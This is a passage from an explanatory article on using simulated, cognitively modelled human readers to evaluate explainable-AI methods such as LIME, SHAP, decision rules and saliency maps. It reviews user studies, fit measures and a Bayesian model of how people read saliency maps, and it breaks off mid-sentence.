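# Using cognitive models of human readers to evaluate AI explanation methods

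## Explanation methods, comprehension and the case for a simulated reader

Banks, hospitals and factories now use machine-learning models that nobody can understand by inspecting them. A neural network that sorts loan applications may pass a dozen facts about each applicant through thousands of numerical parameters, and a printout of those parameters would help neither the applicant nor the bank. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making such systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Its main products are explanation methods, which produce an account of an AI model's output or behaviour for a person to read.

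AI explanations differ greatly in form, and researchers have seldom tested several forms on the same people with the same task. One proposed remedy is a simulated reader, a program that reads the explanations and does a task with them in a person's place. Two such programs, CoAX and CoXAM, appeared in 2026. Both are cognitive reader models, meaning they represent mental steps and limits such as recall, similarity judgement and effort. If such a program made the mistakes that people make, developers could test every explanation method on it and compare the scores.

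### The formats

Much of the research concerns feature attribution. A feature is one item of input, such as an applicant's income or a wine's alcohol content. Feature attribution gives each feature a score that is positive if the feature supports the AI's output and negative if it counts against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a common method that samples inputs close to the one being explained, records the AI's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, another common method, divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Feature importance is simpler and shows only the strength of each feature. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) produced it by setting all negative attributions to zero, so readers saw only the features that supported the output.

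Rules are if-then conditions, often arranged as a decision tree that the reader follows from the top, one threshold at a time. Weights are a table of factors from a linear model. The reader multiplies each feature's value by its factor and adds up the products. Images are usually explained with a saliency map, which marks the regions that most influenced the output. Concept-based explanations relate the output to ideas that people already have names for, such as stripes in a photograph of a zebra. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, now mostly written by a language model.

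Some of these accounts are local and cover a single decision, as LIME's do. Others are global and use one tree or one table of factors to represent the AI's behaviour on all inputs.

A small example shows how much the format matters. Suppose an AI has graded a wine as high quality. The thresholds below come from a path that a participant read aloud in a study from *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which introduced CoXAM. The factors are invented.

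| Feature | Value | Weights: factor | Weights: value × factor | Rules: condition on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 13 | +0.8 | +10.40 | above 11 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.40 | −5 | −2.00 | below 0.56 |
| Sulphates | 0.77 | +2 | +1.54 | above 0.5 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −8.50 | |
| Result | | | +1.44, so high | high |

The tree and the table both give the wine a high grade. Lowering the sulphates to 0.45 moves the wine to the other side of the tree's last threshold, so the tree's grade becomes low. The table's total falls only to 0.80, which is still positive, so its grade stays high. Lowering the alcohol to 11.1 instead brings the table's total just below zero, which changes its grade to low, while the wine stays on the same path of the tree and keeps its high grade. Both formats are simplified copies of the AI, so only running the AI itself would show which is right about the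 altered wine. They also require different mental work, since the reader makes a few comparisons with the tree but does some arithmetic with decimals with the table.

### Comprehension as a prediction task

Two tasks can test whether a reader has understood either version. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed both, among other tests, and most later work has adopted them in some form. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must work out the AI's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and must say what would have to change for the AI to give a different one.

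In symbols, the AI turns an input $x$ into an output $\hat{y} = f(x)$, and an explanation method $g$ produces an explanation $e = g(x, \hat{y}, f)$. The reader's answer in the forward task is $\breve{y} = h(x, e)$, where $h$ stands for whatever goes on in the reader's head. Over $N$ trials,

$$\text{forward accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\breve{y}_k = \hat{y}_k),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. In the counterfactual task of the CoXAM study the reader edits one feature and so produces a new input $\breve{x}'$. The edit succeeds if it flips the AI's output:

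$$\text{counterfactual accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(f(\breve{x}'_k) \neq \hat{y}_k).$$

With two equally frequent labels, a reader who guesses will get 50 per cent on the forward task. The editing task has no fixed chance score, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

In another version of the counterfactual task, people see an input that the researchers have already altered and predict what the AI will do with it. Hase and Bansal (2020) used this version in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. The prediction has two possible answers, so random guessing again gives an expected accuracy of 50 per cent. Two studies that both report "counterfactual simulation" can therefore have measured different skills.

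In all these tasks, the correct answer is whatever the AI said, even if the AI was wrong. A reader who rightly judges a wine to be poor is marked wrong if the AI rated it highly. If the AI is usually right, people can score well by judging the wine themselves and ignoring the explanation. Hase and Bansal prevented this by balancing the items so that the AI was wrong as often as it was right. Some explanations also give away the answer. The signed scores in a feature attribution add up to the AI's answer, so people can work it out by comparing the lengths of the bars. For that reason, Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. The CoAX and CoXAM studies tested people both with and without the explanation in view, which separates reading an explanation from learning from it.

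In this line of research, "comprehension" means simulatability, the share of outputs that a reader can predict after seeing explanations. The word's ordinary meaning is wider. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how", each of which can be shallow or deep. Native speakers of English choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" but often cannot state the rule, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. Someone who has read everything about spinning wheels but never touched one has deep comprehension and shallow enabledness.

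Buschmeier and colleagues' own XAI example is a bank's website that refuses a client a loan and lets her ask what would have happened with another income, amount or term. She gains comprehension by learning that the inputs depend on one another and that small changes to several may affect the decision more than a large change to one. With more experimenting, she can predict how a change in her details would affect the decision, which they count as enabledness. Deep understanding of both kinds gives her what they call agency, the ability to work out which loans she can get and which of her circumstances she could change to get the one she wanted.

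In this vocabulary, simulation tasks measure enabledness, and someone who scores high may know little about how the system works. But the account Buschmeier and colleagues give also partly supports using these tasks. They hold that comprehension and enabledness grow together, that the deepest enabledness requires some comprehension, and that comprehension can be observed only through what a person can do. A prediction score is then indirect evidence of knowledge, as a driving test is of knowing the traffic rules. It is weaker evidence of agency, because a client may predict perfectly that a higher income would have got her the loan and still have no way to raise her income.

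### Why user studies have not produced a ranking

Once the tasks are defined, the most direct way to compare explanation methods is to test them all on people and rank them. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a matrix of such results, with real-world tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. They conceded that it would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application. Ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred studies, and each new method would add ten more.

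Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid 335 people £9 each, about £3,000 in total, for the main CoAX study, which compared two kinds of explanation with none. They excluded another 165 people who failed a screening test. Beyond these fees, such a study needs design, recruitment and ethical approval, and the fees would be much higher for doctors or loan officers than for online participants. These obstacles help explain why only about a fifth of projects that evaluate explanations involve people, a figure that Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) take from an earlier survey in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*.

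Existing studies measure different things. Rong and colleagues sorted 97 papers with human participants into four groups by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of person and AI. To measure understanding, some researchers tested people and others asked them how well they felt they had understood. Explanations tended to raise people's sense of understanding, but their effect on tested understanding was mixed.

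Rules and weights make a good case history because the argument about them predates XAI. As Bin Rawshan and colleagues recount in the CoXAM paper, psychologists studying human judgement found that adding up the relevant cues, even with equal weights, does very well against informal rules. Others found that short explicit rules can rival regression when time or information is scarce. The modern debate began in 2018, when the inventors of LIME introduced Anchors, a method that explains a decision with a short rule giving conditions under which the AI will very probably produce the same output. Their tests on people favoured rules, as Anchors improved the precision of predictions and reduced effort on some forward simulation tasks.

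Two years later Hase and Bansal ran the same tests on LIME, Anchors and three other methods. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples of the AI's behaviour without explanations and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. Any improvement should come from the explanations. The counterfactual test also compared people's answers before and after they saw explanations. The two datasets were a set of film reviews and a table of personal records from which the AI predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

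LIME raised accuracy on the income table by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of plus or minus 8.8 points. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6. On film reviews, neither gained as much as two points. Later papers have cited this as a result in favour of weights, but the evidence is weak. The gap between LIME and Anchors is about six points, well within the uncertainty of the two estimates. LIME's gain on the income table was the only clear one among ten pairings of method and dataset. If the ten were independent and none had a real effect, at least one would still have a p-value as small as LIME's 0.014 about 13 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal advised caution because their intervals were wide.

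Part of the conflict probably comes from how the studies scored answers. An Anchors rule covers only the inputs that meet its conditions. Hase and Bansal noted that they required people to answer every item, unlike the Anchors study, so a narrow but precise rule gained no advantage. Which choice is fairer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who can pass doubtful cases to a colleague may well prefer a precise rule, even if it covers fewer cases.

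The counterfactual test showed the same limit. For one film review, the Anchors rule for the AI's positive verdict consisted only of the word "bittersweet". The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave readers no basis for predicting the AI's verdict. No other method helped with that item either, and 7 of 13 answers were right after people had seen explanations. Across both datasets, the only method that clearly improved accuracy on the counterfactual test was one that Hase and Bansal had adapted themselves, which shows the reader a similar known case, called a prototype. It added 9.5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6, but did not improve forward simulation.

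Other studies cited in the CoXAM paper split in the same way. One found linear weights more useful when people edited texts to change the AI's decision, and a large comparison found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that no format is best everywhere and that the outcome depends on the task and the data. That seems right, but it gives little help to a developer choosing a format for a particular product. It also doesn't explain why a format fails. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult while predicting. If memory limited their performance, the experiment tested how memorable the explanations were as much as how clear they were, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

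### What a simulated reader would add

Developers already have a cheap alternative to user studies, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded evaluation. It replaces the human with a formula, such as the number of features in the explanation. But nothing guarantees that the formula tracks what people can do with an explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended such measures mainly where experiments with people had already validated them.

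A simulated reader is a formula of this kind that models more of how a person thinks. Its designers watch people use explanations, identify their reasoning strategies (the sequences of mental steps they follow), and turn these into a program with adjustable settings for things like forgetting. They then fit the settings to the recorded answers of real participants. Each run of the program with its own settings is a virtual participant. Experimenters can add another hundred virtual participants at almost no cost, and can change the number of features or training examples at will. They can also trace an error to the strategy that produced it, which they can't do from percentages alone.

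Rong and colleagues mention simulated users as a cost-saving direction for research, and the CoXAM paper explicitly mentions benchmarking disparate techniques. In the CoAX paper, Bin Rawshan and colleagues are more cautious. They reserve the model for forming and testing preliminary hypotheses, and they hold that conclusive claims still need real user studies. Using such models as a common benchmark would therefore go beyond what some of the people who build them support.

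### Two measures of misfit

Any such claim rests on how closely the program matches real answers, and the papers mostly report this with two numbers. On each trial the program assigns a probability to every possible answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it gave to the answer the person actually chose on trial $i$. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

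The negative log-likelihood is zero for a program that was certain and right on every trial, and it grows quickly when the program was confident and wrong. A program that gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per trial, or 27.7 over 40 trials. Some papers report the average per trial instead of the total, so figures from different tables may need converting before they can be compared.

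A program with more adjustable settings can fit almost anything a little better. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, corrects for this with a penalty for each of the $k$ fitted parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = 2 \times \text{total NLL} + k \ln n.$$

Lower is better for both. Take a person who gets 30 of 40 trials right, so that $\ln n = 3.69$, and two invented programs:

- One parameter, a flat 75 per cent chance of a correct answer on every trial: NLL 22.5, BIC = 45.0 + 3.7 = 48.7.
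- Three parameters for memory, speed and noise: NLL 19.5, BIC = 39.0 + 11.1 = 50.1.

The three-parameter program fits the answers better but has a worse BIC, because the improvement is too small to offset the penalty for two extra parameters. The flat program reproduces the person's accuracy exactly but doesn't predict which ten items the person will get wrong. A match between average human and simulated accuracy is therefore a much weaker result than a low NLL on individual answers.

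### The benchmark claim in five premises

The claim that a reader model could rank explanation methods for people is really several claims, and they can fail separately.

1. *Comprehension shows in predicting the AI.* The simulation tasks assume this, and the argument of Buschmeier and colleagues that knowledge only becomes visible in abilities lends it some support. A person can also predict well from habit, or by adding up bars without any idea of what they stand for. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, saw promise in prediction tasks for studying people's mental models of an AI, but in combination with interviews afterwards.

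2. *A model can predict how well people do this.* Here the NLL and BIC figures count. For a benchmark, the program need not foresee every slip of every reader, but it must get the differences between methods right. Those differences are often only a few percentage points, as with LIME and Anchors, so a program can fit individual answers respectably and still put two methods in the wrong order.

3. *One model can read every format in the comparison.* Doshi-Velez and Kim asked in 2017 how anyone should compare a model with few features to a model with few prototypes, and the question carries over to explanations. CoXAM handles factor tables and decision trees. A saliency map calls for something like eyesight and a written rationale for a command of language. If a separate program read each format, a gap in the scores might come from the programs and not from the explanations.

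4. *Its predictions hold for methods and people that played no part in fitting it.* Otherwise the program can only reproduce studies that somebody has already run, and the developer of a new method would have to pay for the very experiment that the benchmark was meant to spare her. People are as much of a hurdle as methods. The reasoning strategies in CoAX came from 20 undergraduates at one university, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues themselves expect that experts or older people might reason in ways that the model lacks.

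5. *The order it gives is the order that matters to users.* People want explanations for many purposes: to contest a decision, to catch a mistake, to know when to overrule the machine. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the explanations people rated highly were the ones that helped them predict, so a ranking by comprehension may differ from a ranking by satisfaction, and either may differ from a ranking by the quality of people's decisions. Nor does a comprehension score establish that an explanation is true to the AI. Bin Rawshan and colleagues add a warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it: developers who tune their explanations to please CoAX could neglect everything that CoAX leaves out.

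## What makes a reader model cognitive

A cognitive reader model must answer the same questions as the people in a study, so that researchers can compare the answers one by one. It must also reach each answer by simulating a reader's mental steps and limits, so that its mistakes come from forgetting something or skipping a step. A formula that counts the bars in a chart or a neural network that has learned to give the right answers can also take a reader's place, but neither is a cognitive model because neither represents anything that goes on in a reader's head.

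A simpler program may predict people's results just as well while the explanation stays on the screen. The CoAX and CoXAM studies included the harder case, in which readers can no longer see the explanation and must rely on memory, as a loan officer would a week after a training session.

### Complexity counts

The simplest substitutes for human readers estimate from the explanation alone how hard it will be to read. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) did this in *COGAM* for charts that explain house price predictions. A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts a price by adding up one curve per feature, so its explanation is a grid of line charts. A sparse linear model has a single weight for each of a few features, so it needs only one bar chart. COGAM is a hybrid that keeps the most informative curves and turns the rest into bars or drops them.

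To put the three on one scale, Abdul and colleagues drew on research into graph reading, which suggests that people break a curve into pieces where it changes direction. A curve with $t$ turning points therefore has $t+1$ "visual chunks". The mental load of the whole display is

$$\text{load} \propto C + \alpha L + \beta B,$$

where $C$ is the number of chunks in all the curved charts, $L$ the number of straight-line charts and $B$ the number of bars. The weights came from 305 people, who each studied one of 27 displays for as long as they liked, knowing that it would disappear before the questions. Each curved chunk added 0.039 to the logarithm of the reading time, each straight-line chart 0.071 and each bar 0.048. A straight-line chart thus costs about 1.8 times as much as a curved chunk, and a bar about 1.2 times as much. (The paper gives $\beta$ as 0.686, but that figure matches the cost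 of a bar relative to a straight-line chart.) With these weights, an invented display of one three-chunk curve and five bars scores 0.36 and a plain chart of twelve bars scores 0.58, so the hybrid should take less time to read.

Even with age and recall accuracy as controls, the regression explained only about a third of the variation in log reading time. The coefficient for chunks was also negative once the regression accounted for the number of curved charts. Abdul and colleagues found an increase in reading time per chunk only because charts and chunks rose together in the study, which let them merge the two terms. The data are better evidence that adding charts increases reading time than that adding bends does.

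In the main study, 398 people each saw one of the three explanations. People read the hybrid as quickly as the linear model, and faster than the GAM. Later, with the chart back on the screen, they estimated how much the price would change if one factor moved from one value to another. The GAM group was the most accurate, followed by the hybrid group and then the linear group. One participant complained that the multipliers left much of the maths to the reader. A developer who looked only at load could have picked the linear model, even though its group was the least accurate at this task.

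### Likeness to human gaze

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, compared saliency maps with where people look. They tracked the eyes of 62 people who viewed 160 photographs, each with a label such as "zebra", and typed reasons why the label fitted. Some participants looked widely over the picture, while others concentrated on a few spots. Those who looked more widely tended to give reasons that two data scientists rated higher, with a correlation of 0.48 after adjusting for the participants' English. Yang and colleagues therefore built their human saliency benchmark only from the gaze of the group that looked widely. The correlation may just reflect diligence, since a diligent participant would probably look around more and also write more.

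Eye-tracking is too expensive to repeat for every new image, so Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the gaze map from an image and its label. They used it to produce maps for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and measured how closely three saliency methods matched these maps. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the AI's output changes, matched them most closely.

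This score rewards a method for marking what people would look at, whether or not the AI used it. Suppose an AI recognises a species of fish by the angler's hands around it. A faithful map would mark the hands and teach people something important about the AI, but it would score badly. The participants in the eye-tracking study explained labels and never had to predict what an AI would do, so their data support the benchmark as a measure of human attention, not of how well people understand an AI.

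### Trained predictors

Another kind of substitute learns to do the reader's task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents a general procedure for this called SimEvals. The researcher first generates examples that contain what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details with a SHAP score for each, and the correct answer to the study's question. She then trains a separate machine-learning model, the agent, for each explanation method and tests every agent on new examples. If the agent with LIME scores higher than the agent with SHAP, LIME's explanations contain more usable information for that question.

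Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used the human results from Hase and Bansal. For a counterfactual task, they showed people a piece of furniture with its height, length and price, and asked whether a longer one would cost more. In the last task, people had to tell whether an AI had been trained on faulty data, in which an average had replaced some of the ages. They recruited 80 people for each of the two new studies.

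| Task | Explanation | Agent, % correct | People, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Counterfactual (furniture) | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | AI's prediction only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

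The agents had 16 training examples in the first two tasks, and each question in the last task came with 1,000 data points. People did much worse than the agents on every task, and Chen and colleagues say that an agent's accuracy does not predict human accuracy. They claim only that a large gap in accuracy between two agents corresponds to a large gap between two groups of people.

The furniture task is good evidence for that claim. LIME was far ahead among the agents and significantly ahead among the people because its linear model describes the AI's behaviour near the item in question, so the sign of its score for length usually shows whether a longer item would cost more. A positive SHAP score for length means that the item's present length raised the price, but not that more length would raise it further. In the same task, GAM scores helped nobody, although GAM line charts had produced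 the best counterfactual answers in the COGAM study. Unlike a single score, a line chart shows what happens at other values of a feature.

Smaller gaps are less informative. With 16 training examples, the furniture agent without an explanation slightly outperformed the GAM agent, which slightly outperformed the SHAP agent. With 1,000 examples, the order reversed. The agreement on forward simulation is also weaker than it looks, because Hase and Bansal's data were too noisy to separate LIME from Anchors.

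Chen and colleagues' pilot studies show what the agents leave out. Participants struggled with the furniture task when items had three or more features, probably from information overload, so the final version had two. An early, fuller description of the importance scores also misled many participants, who took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, so the researchers shortened the instructions. An agent that receives columns of numbers could not have revealed the problem with the wording.

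Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, came closer to a cognitive model by stating their agent's limits. The agent is a decision tree no more than two levels deep, because they assumed that people would have trouble with deeper logic in a single session, and it receives numbers rounded to one significant figure. A second version, with a limited "cognitive budget", uses only the two features with the largest weights when the task requires a weighted sum of all the features. Nofshin and colleagues warn that using a language model as the agent would hide such assumptions.

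They compared properties of explanations rather than named methods such as LIME and SHAP. They called an explanation faithful if it closely reproduced the AI's behaviour, sparse if most of its weights were zero, and robust if it stayed much the same for similar inputs. The simulations predicted that faithful explanations would be best for checking whether an AI had used a forbidden feature, and robust ones for judging the effect of a changed input. For forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations would do equally well, but readers with a limited budget would do best with sparse ones. Human participants then did the same tasks in a story about treating extraterrestrials, where they could not draw on prior knowledge. Some worked under time pressure to imitate the limited budget.

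The simulations had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven appeared among the 156 participants who passed the comprehension checks, and 13 appeared among the top-scoring half of each group. No significant difference went the other way. The groups had a median of only 10 people, so the study could easily have missed real differences. But 13 out of 17 overstates the model's accuracy. The top half can be identified only after the test, and dropping the lower half of each group narrows the spread of scores, which makes differences easier to detect. Nofshin and colleagues also deliberately included test items that the agent had answered correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with the others.

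The limited budget, the most cognitive part of the model, had the least support. It produced five of the 17 predictions, and under time pressure none reached significance across all participants. Among the top half of participants, however, sparse explanations beat faithful ones, as predicted.

Participants also wrote down their strategies, some of which differed from the agent's. In the forbidden-feature task, people tended to check whether the feature's weight was exactly zero. The agent's tree used the highest cut-off that fitted its ten training examples, so it missed small weights that people noticed. In the counterfactual task, the simulation correctly ranked robust explanations as more helpful, but partly for the wrong reason, because some participants who had them ignored them and worked out the AI's behaviour from the examples.

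### Ideal agents

Economists and statisticians often judge a decision against the best one possible with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to people who make their own prediction, see an AI's recommendation and then decide which to follow. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker who knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case and always follows the one with the higher expected payoff.

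In an invented set of 100 cases, a loan officer and an AI disagree, and each correct decision earns one point. The AI has an 80 per cent chance of being right in 50 of the cases and a 30 per cent chance in the other 50. The officer is right whenever the AI is wrong. Always following the AI earns 55 points on average, and always following the officer earns 45, so the baseline is the higher score, $R_\varnothing = 55$. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the first 50 cases and the officer in the rest, for an average of $40 + 35 = 75$ points, the benchmark $R$. The difference, $\Delta = 20$, is the most that combining the officer and the AI can add to the baseline.

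Suppose the real officer follows the AI in 40 of the first 50 cases and 30 of the others. Her expected score is $B = 57$. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 70 times would pick better cases and earn $R^m = 67$. Guo and colleagues use this intermediate figure to divide her shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} = \frac{75-67}{20} = 0.4,$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta} = \frac{67-57}{20} = 0.5.$$

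Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had not considered.

The framework is useful for analysing a user study but cannot replace one. In a footnote, Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation would not change the rational decision-maker's choice, because it adds nothing to what she can already infer from the case and the AI's recommendation. The benchmark is therefore the same for every explanation method, and for no explanation at all. Researchers can find a difference between methods only by testing people, and can then divide that difference by $\Delta$ to compare it across settings.

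### CUE, a borderline case

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang et al., 2025) describes CUE as a cognitive model of understanding explanations. It divides understanding into perception, comprehension and interpretation, and links each stage to a property of the explanation. Legibility supports perception, as with the contrast in a heatmap. Readability supports comprehension, as with a decision tree that has few branches. Interpretability supports interpretation, as when a rejected loan applicant learns what income would have got her the loan. The reader's goals and prior knowledge influence the whole process.

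CUE describes stages and what affects them, but it has no rule for predicting a person's response to a given heatmap. Labarta and colleagues tested it on 455 people, who saw heatmaps in three colour schemes and judged whether an AI had classified the images correctly. Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, close to guessing. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were about as accurate as the rest, but they reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. Cividis, a scheme designed for people with colour-vision deficiency, did not help. The gap in reported efficiency between the two groups was 0.52 with Cividis and 0.25 with an ordinary blue-white-red scheme, on a scale from −1 to 1.

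These results seem too weak to support Labarta and colleagues' conclusion that they validate CUE. CUE implies that trouble with perception should carry over into the later stages, but accuracy, their measure of interpretation, showed no such effect. It could hardly have shown one, because everybody was close to chance. The study does support the more modest claim that people with impaired vision find heatmaps more tiring to use. CUE has the mental stages that the trained predictors lack, and it would become a cognitive reader model if someone added rules for computing an answer from those stages.

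### When the explanation disappears

When people work from memory, COGAM's load score predicts which explanations they will recall better, but not what they will answer. Abdul and colleagues removed the chart and asked people to redraw the curves and reset the bars from memory. People recalled the hybrid and the linear model equally well, and both better than the GAM, which matches the lower load scores of those two models. But the score is the same whether a minute or a month has passed, and it doesn't predict which part of the chart a person will forget. Removing the chart doesn't affect the gaze benchmark, because it compares a saliency map with a gaze map and doesn't use readers' answers.

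Chen and colleagues' agents receive an explanation with every test item, so removing it leaves their input incomplete. One could instead use the agent that never had explanations, but that amounts to predicting that people learn nothing lasting from the explanations they study. Hase and Bansal's participants had no explanations for the test items, so their task was harder than that of the agents they were compared with. If their gain with LIME was real, they remembered something from the explanations they had studied, and the agent without explanations would have predicted no gain.

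Nofshin and colleagues kept the explanation available throughout, but they suggest that zeros could represent a missing explanation. In their forbidden-feature task, a weight of zero already means that the AI did not use the feature. A tree that had learned this would output "not used" whenever the explanation was missing, a mistake that few people would make. Their "memory model" filters the information that reaches the agent on each trial, but it doesn't store explanations for later.

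Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker never needed the explanation, so losing it makes no difference. CUE does include memory, since its readers encode what they see into an internal representation, but it doesn't specify how quickly that representation fades.

A cognitive reader model has to specify what the reader stored in memory and how much of it remains. In the earlier decision tree, the path for high-quality wine had three conditions, the last of which was a minimum for sulphates. A simulated reader that has forgotten this last condition will still be right about every wine with enough sulphates, but it will wrongly give a high grade to wines that meet only the first two conditions. An experimenter can check whether people make their mistakes on those same wines.

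### Whether ranking needs a cognitive model

In the recorded talk *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik compares explainable AI with cognitive science. Cognitive scientists explain natural intelligence by building cognitive models, but researchers in explainable AI mostly do not build such models of artificial intelligence. Zednik argues that their explanations are deficient by the standards of cognitive science, and that the field needs cognitive models to promote fairness, robustness and high performance. He seems to mean models of the AI system, but the argument also applies to models of the reader. If a program reproduces people's scores but not their reasoning, a developer cannot learn from it why an explanation failed or what to change.

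One reply is that ranking explanation methods requires less of a reader model than explaining how people think. The furniture agents identified the one helpful method without modelling human thought. Nofshin and colleagues also tried a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method in place of the decision tree, and their simulation results were not sensitive to the choice. That suggests the results depended mostly on the information in the explanations. If so, a developer who wants to cut ten candidate methods to three before a user study could use whichever program needs the fewest resources.

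The reply seems right about ruling out explanations that cannot work. An explanation that lacks the necessary information will fail with any reader, and a trained agent can detect this quickly. But an agent's success does not show that people will succeed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex explanation may raise an agent's accuracy but be harder for people to use. An agent that receives only the numbers will also give the same score to two formats that contain the same information, such as the same weights shown as bars or as a column of decimals, even though people may find one much easier than the other.

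A cognitive model could separate the two formats if it has the right limits. The participants' results gave little support to the assumption that people doing arithmetic in a hurry use only the two largest weights, though it was a reasonable guess. Nofshin and colleagues suggest first running a small pilot study and adjusting settings such as the depth of the tree until the agent's performance matches that of the pilot participants.

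## A Bayesian model of how people read saliency maps

Someone who looks at a saliency map over a photograph has to guess from its bright and dark regions what the AI decided. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a formula for that guess. The paper claims that people expect the AI to judge as they do, and that they read a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. If the map marks the regions they would have marked for a quill, they conclude that the AI classified the image as a quill.

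The first half of the claim came from an earlier experiment. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two labels an AI had given to a photograph. The AI had mislabelled two thirds of the photographs. Without an explanation, people predicted 85 per cent of the AI's correct answers but only 33 per cent of its mistakes, because they mostly chose the label they could see was true. When they were shown saliency maps and example images, they predicted 79 per cent of the correct answers and 44 per cent of the mistakes. The stand-in reader in that experiment was a neural network, and Yang, Folke and Shafto report that its predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers. They replaced it with a short mathematical model from psychology.

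### The formula

Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the saliency map and $c$ a label that the AI might have chosen. The reader's belief after seeing the map follows Bayes' rule, where the sum runs over all the labels on offer:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}.$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is what the reader believes before seeing the map. The model sets it to the share of people who chose label $c$ when they saw the image alone. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is the probability that the reader would have given this map as the explanation for label $c$. Calculating it requires a measure of resemblance and a rule that turns resemblance into a probability.

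The measure is cosine similarity. If $d_c$ is the map that people draw for label $c$, and $i$ runs over the pixels, then

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, d_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_{c,i}^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no marked pixel in common. In a four-pixel image, a saliency map with the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 scores 0.95 against a drawing that marks the first two pixels, and 0 against one that marks the last two.

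The rule comes from Shepard's universal law of generalisation, which the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. To generalise is to apply what one has learned about one thing to another, as when a child who has burned a hand on one stove keeps away from other stoves. Shepard showed that this tendency falls steadily as the two things become less alike, along a curve that is roughly exponential. With $1 - s_c$ as the dissimilarity, the likelihood is

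$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp[-\lambda(1 - s_c)].$$

The only free parameter, $\lambda$, sets how steeply the likelihood falls as dissimilarity increases. If $\lambda$ is 5, each additional 0.1 of dissimilarity reduces the likelihood by 39 per cent.

In an example trial on the trio's conference slides, people choose whether "the robot" will classify an image as a toaster or a quill. With invented numbers, the calculation for such a trial looks like this:

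| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of the map to people's drawing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood with $\lambda = 5$ | $5e^{-3.5} = 0.151$ | $5e^{-1} = 1.839$ |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.106 | 0.552 |
| Posterior | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The reader leaned towards the toaster at first and is now fairly sure that the AI said quill.

With two labels there is a shorter way to the same answer. Dividing one posterior by the other removes everything that the two have in common, which leaves

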